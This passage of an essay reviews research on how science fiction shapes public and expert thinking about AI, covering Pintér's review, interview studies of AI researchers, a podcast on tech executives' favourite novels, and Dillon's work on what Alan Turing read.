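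Kitzinger and Emma Hughes had earlier run twenty focus groups in Britain about technologies such as genetically modified crops and stem cells. People mentioned science fiction often, but many did so ironically or critically, as a quick way to express an attitude. The AI researchers who spoke to Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard talked about *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* in a similar way, so some of what the two found may be true of anyone who discusses technology. Pintér concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for AI and that its effects on the public depend heavily on context. Pintér also finds too few experiments and no long-term studies, which are needed to show cause and effect.

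Pintér's review also includes a study by Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling, who interviewed twenty-five scholars about which stories dominate public discussion of AI and which are missing. The scholars thought that the dominant stories presented AI as either a threat or an easy solution, and that stories about its everyday use were missing. Pintér contrasts this with an analysis by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues, who identified 115 AI systems in science fiction and sorted them into four types, from humanlike characters to infrastructure. Either the experts overlook this variety or the media keep repeating a few examples. Chubb and her colleagues asked about stories in public life, so their interviews provide little evidence about whether fiction influenced the scholars' own research.

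Technology executives name favourite novels as readily as researchers do. The writer Reo Eveleth discussed this in *Building Worlds Through Better Reading (with Reo Eveleth)* (2025), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast on which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna criticise exaggerated claims about AI. The discussion started from an article by the novelist Charles Stross, who argues that billionaires are trying to build the science fiction they grew up with. Eveleth wasn't sure that they are. Elon Musk has called *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* one of his favourite books, though Eveleth thinks he would be the villain in it, and many technology leaders cite Banks's Culture novels, which are about a socialist utopia. Eveleth suspects that these leaders learned more from stories in which a clever, bullied boy turns out to deserve power, and doubts that reading better science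 fiction would change them.

This is the opinion of people hostile to the industry, and Eveleth had no interviews with executives to support it. But the example of Banks shows why it is hard to infer influence from a list of titles. AI researchers told Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard that the Culture novels helped them think about future societies, but an executive could name the same books and care only about the spaceships. A future survey would therefore need to ask what people took from a book as well as whether they had read it.

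### One reader in depth

Dillon's own research has moved from twenty living researchers to Alan Turing. According to the Cambridge Faculty of English, her academic book in progress, *Turing's Literature*, concentrates on the last five years of his life, from May 1949 to June 1954. She connects his work with Butler and Shaw, and also with the philosopher Dorothy Emmet, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the gay fiction of Fred Clayton and Angus Wilson. She offers new readings of a BBC talk, Turing's creative writing and "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which was the subject of Schaffer-Goddard's dissertation. She also aims to show how to study influence rigorously.

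Unlike interviews, written evidence can show what a researcher had read without relying on their memory. Turing, for example, listed Butler's novel *Erewhon* in the bibliography of his 1950 essay, so we know he had it in mind. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, took a similar approach to Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, building an archive from his papers to study the role of literature in his life and work. Neither case can show what is typical of AI researchers, and a critic who looks hard enough for echoes between two texts will usually find some. Dillon seems aware of this temptation. In *Turing and Me*, a more personal book that she is also writing, she plays with resonances between Turing's life and her own that she has "found (or perhaps invented)".

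Some of this research is already out. Dillon's article on "Pryce's Buoy", a short story that Turing based on his own life, appeared in *The Review of English Studies* in July 2026. Her chapter "What Turing Read" is due in spring 2027.
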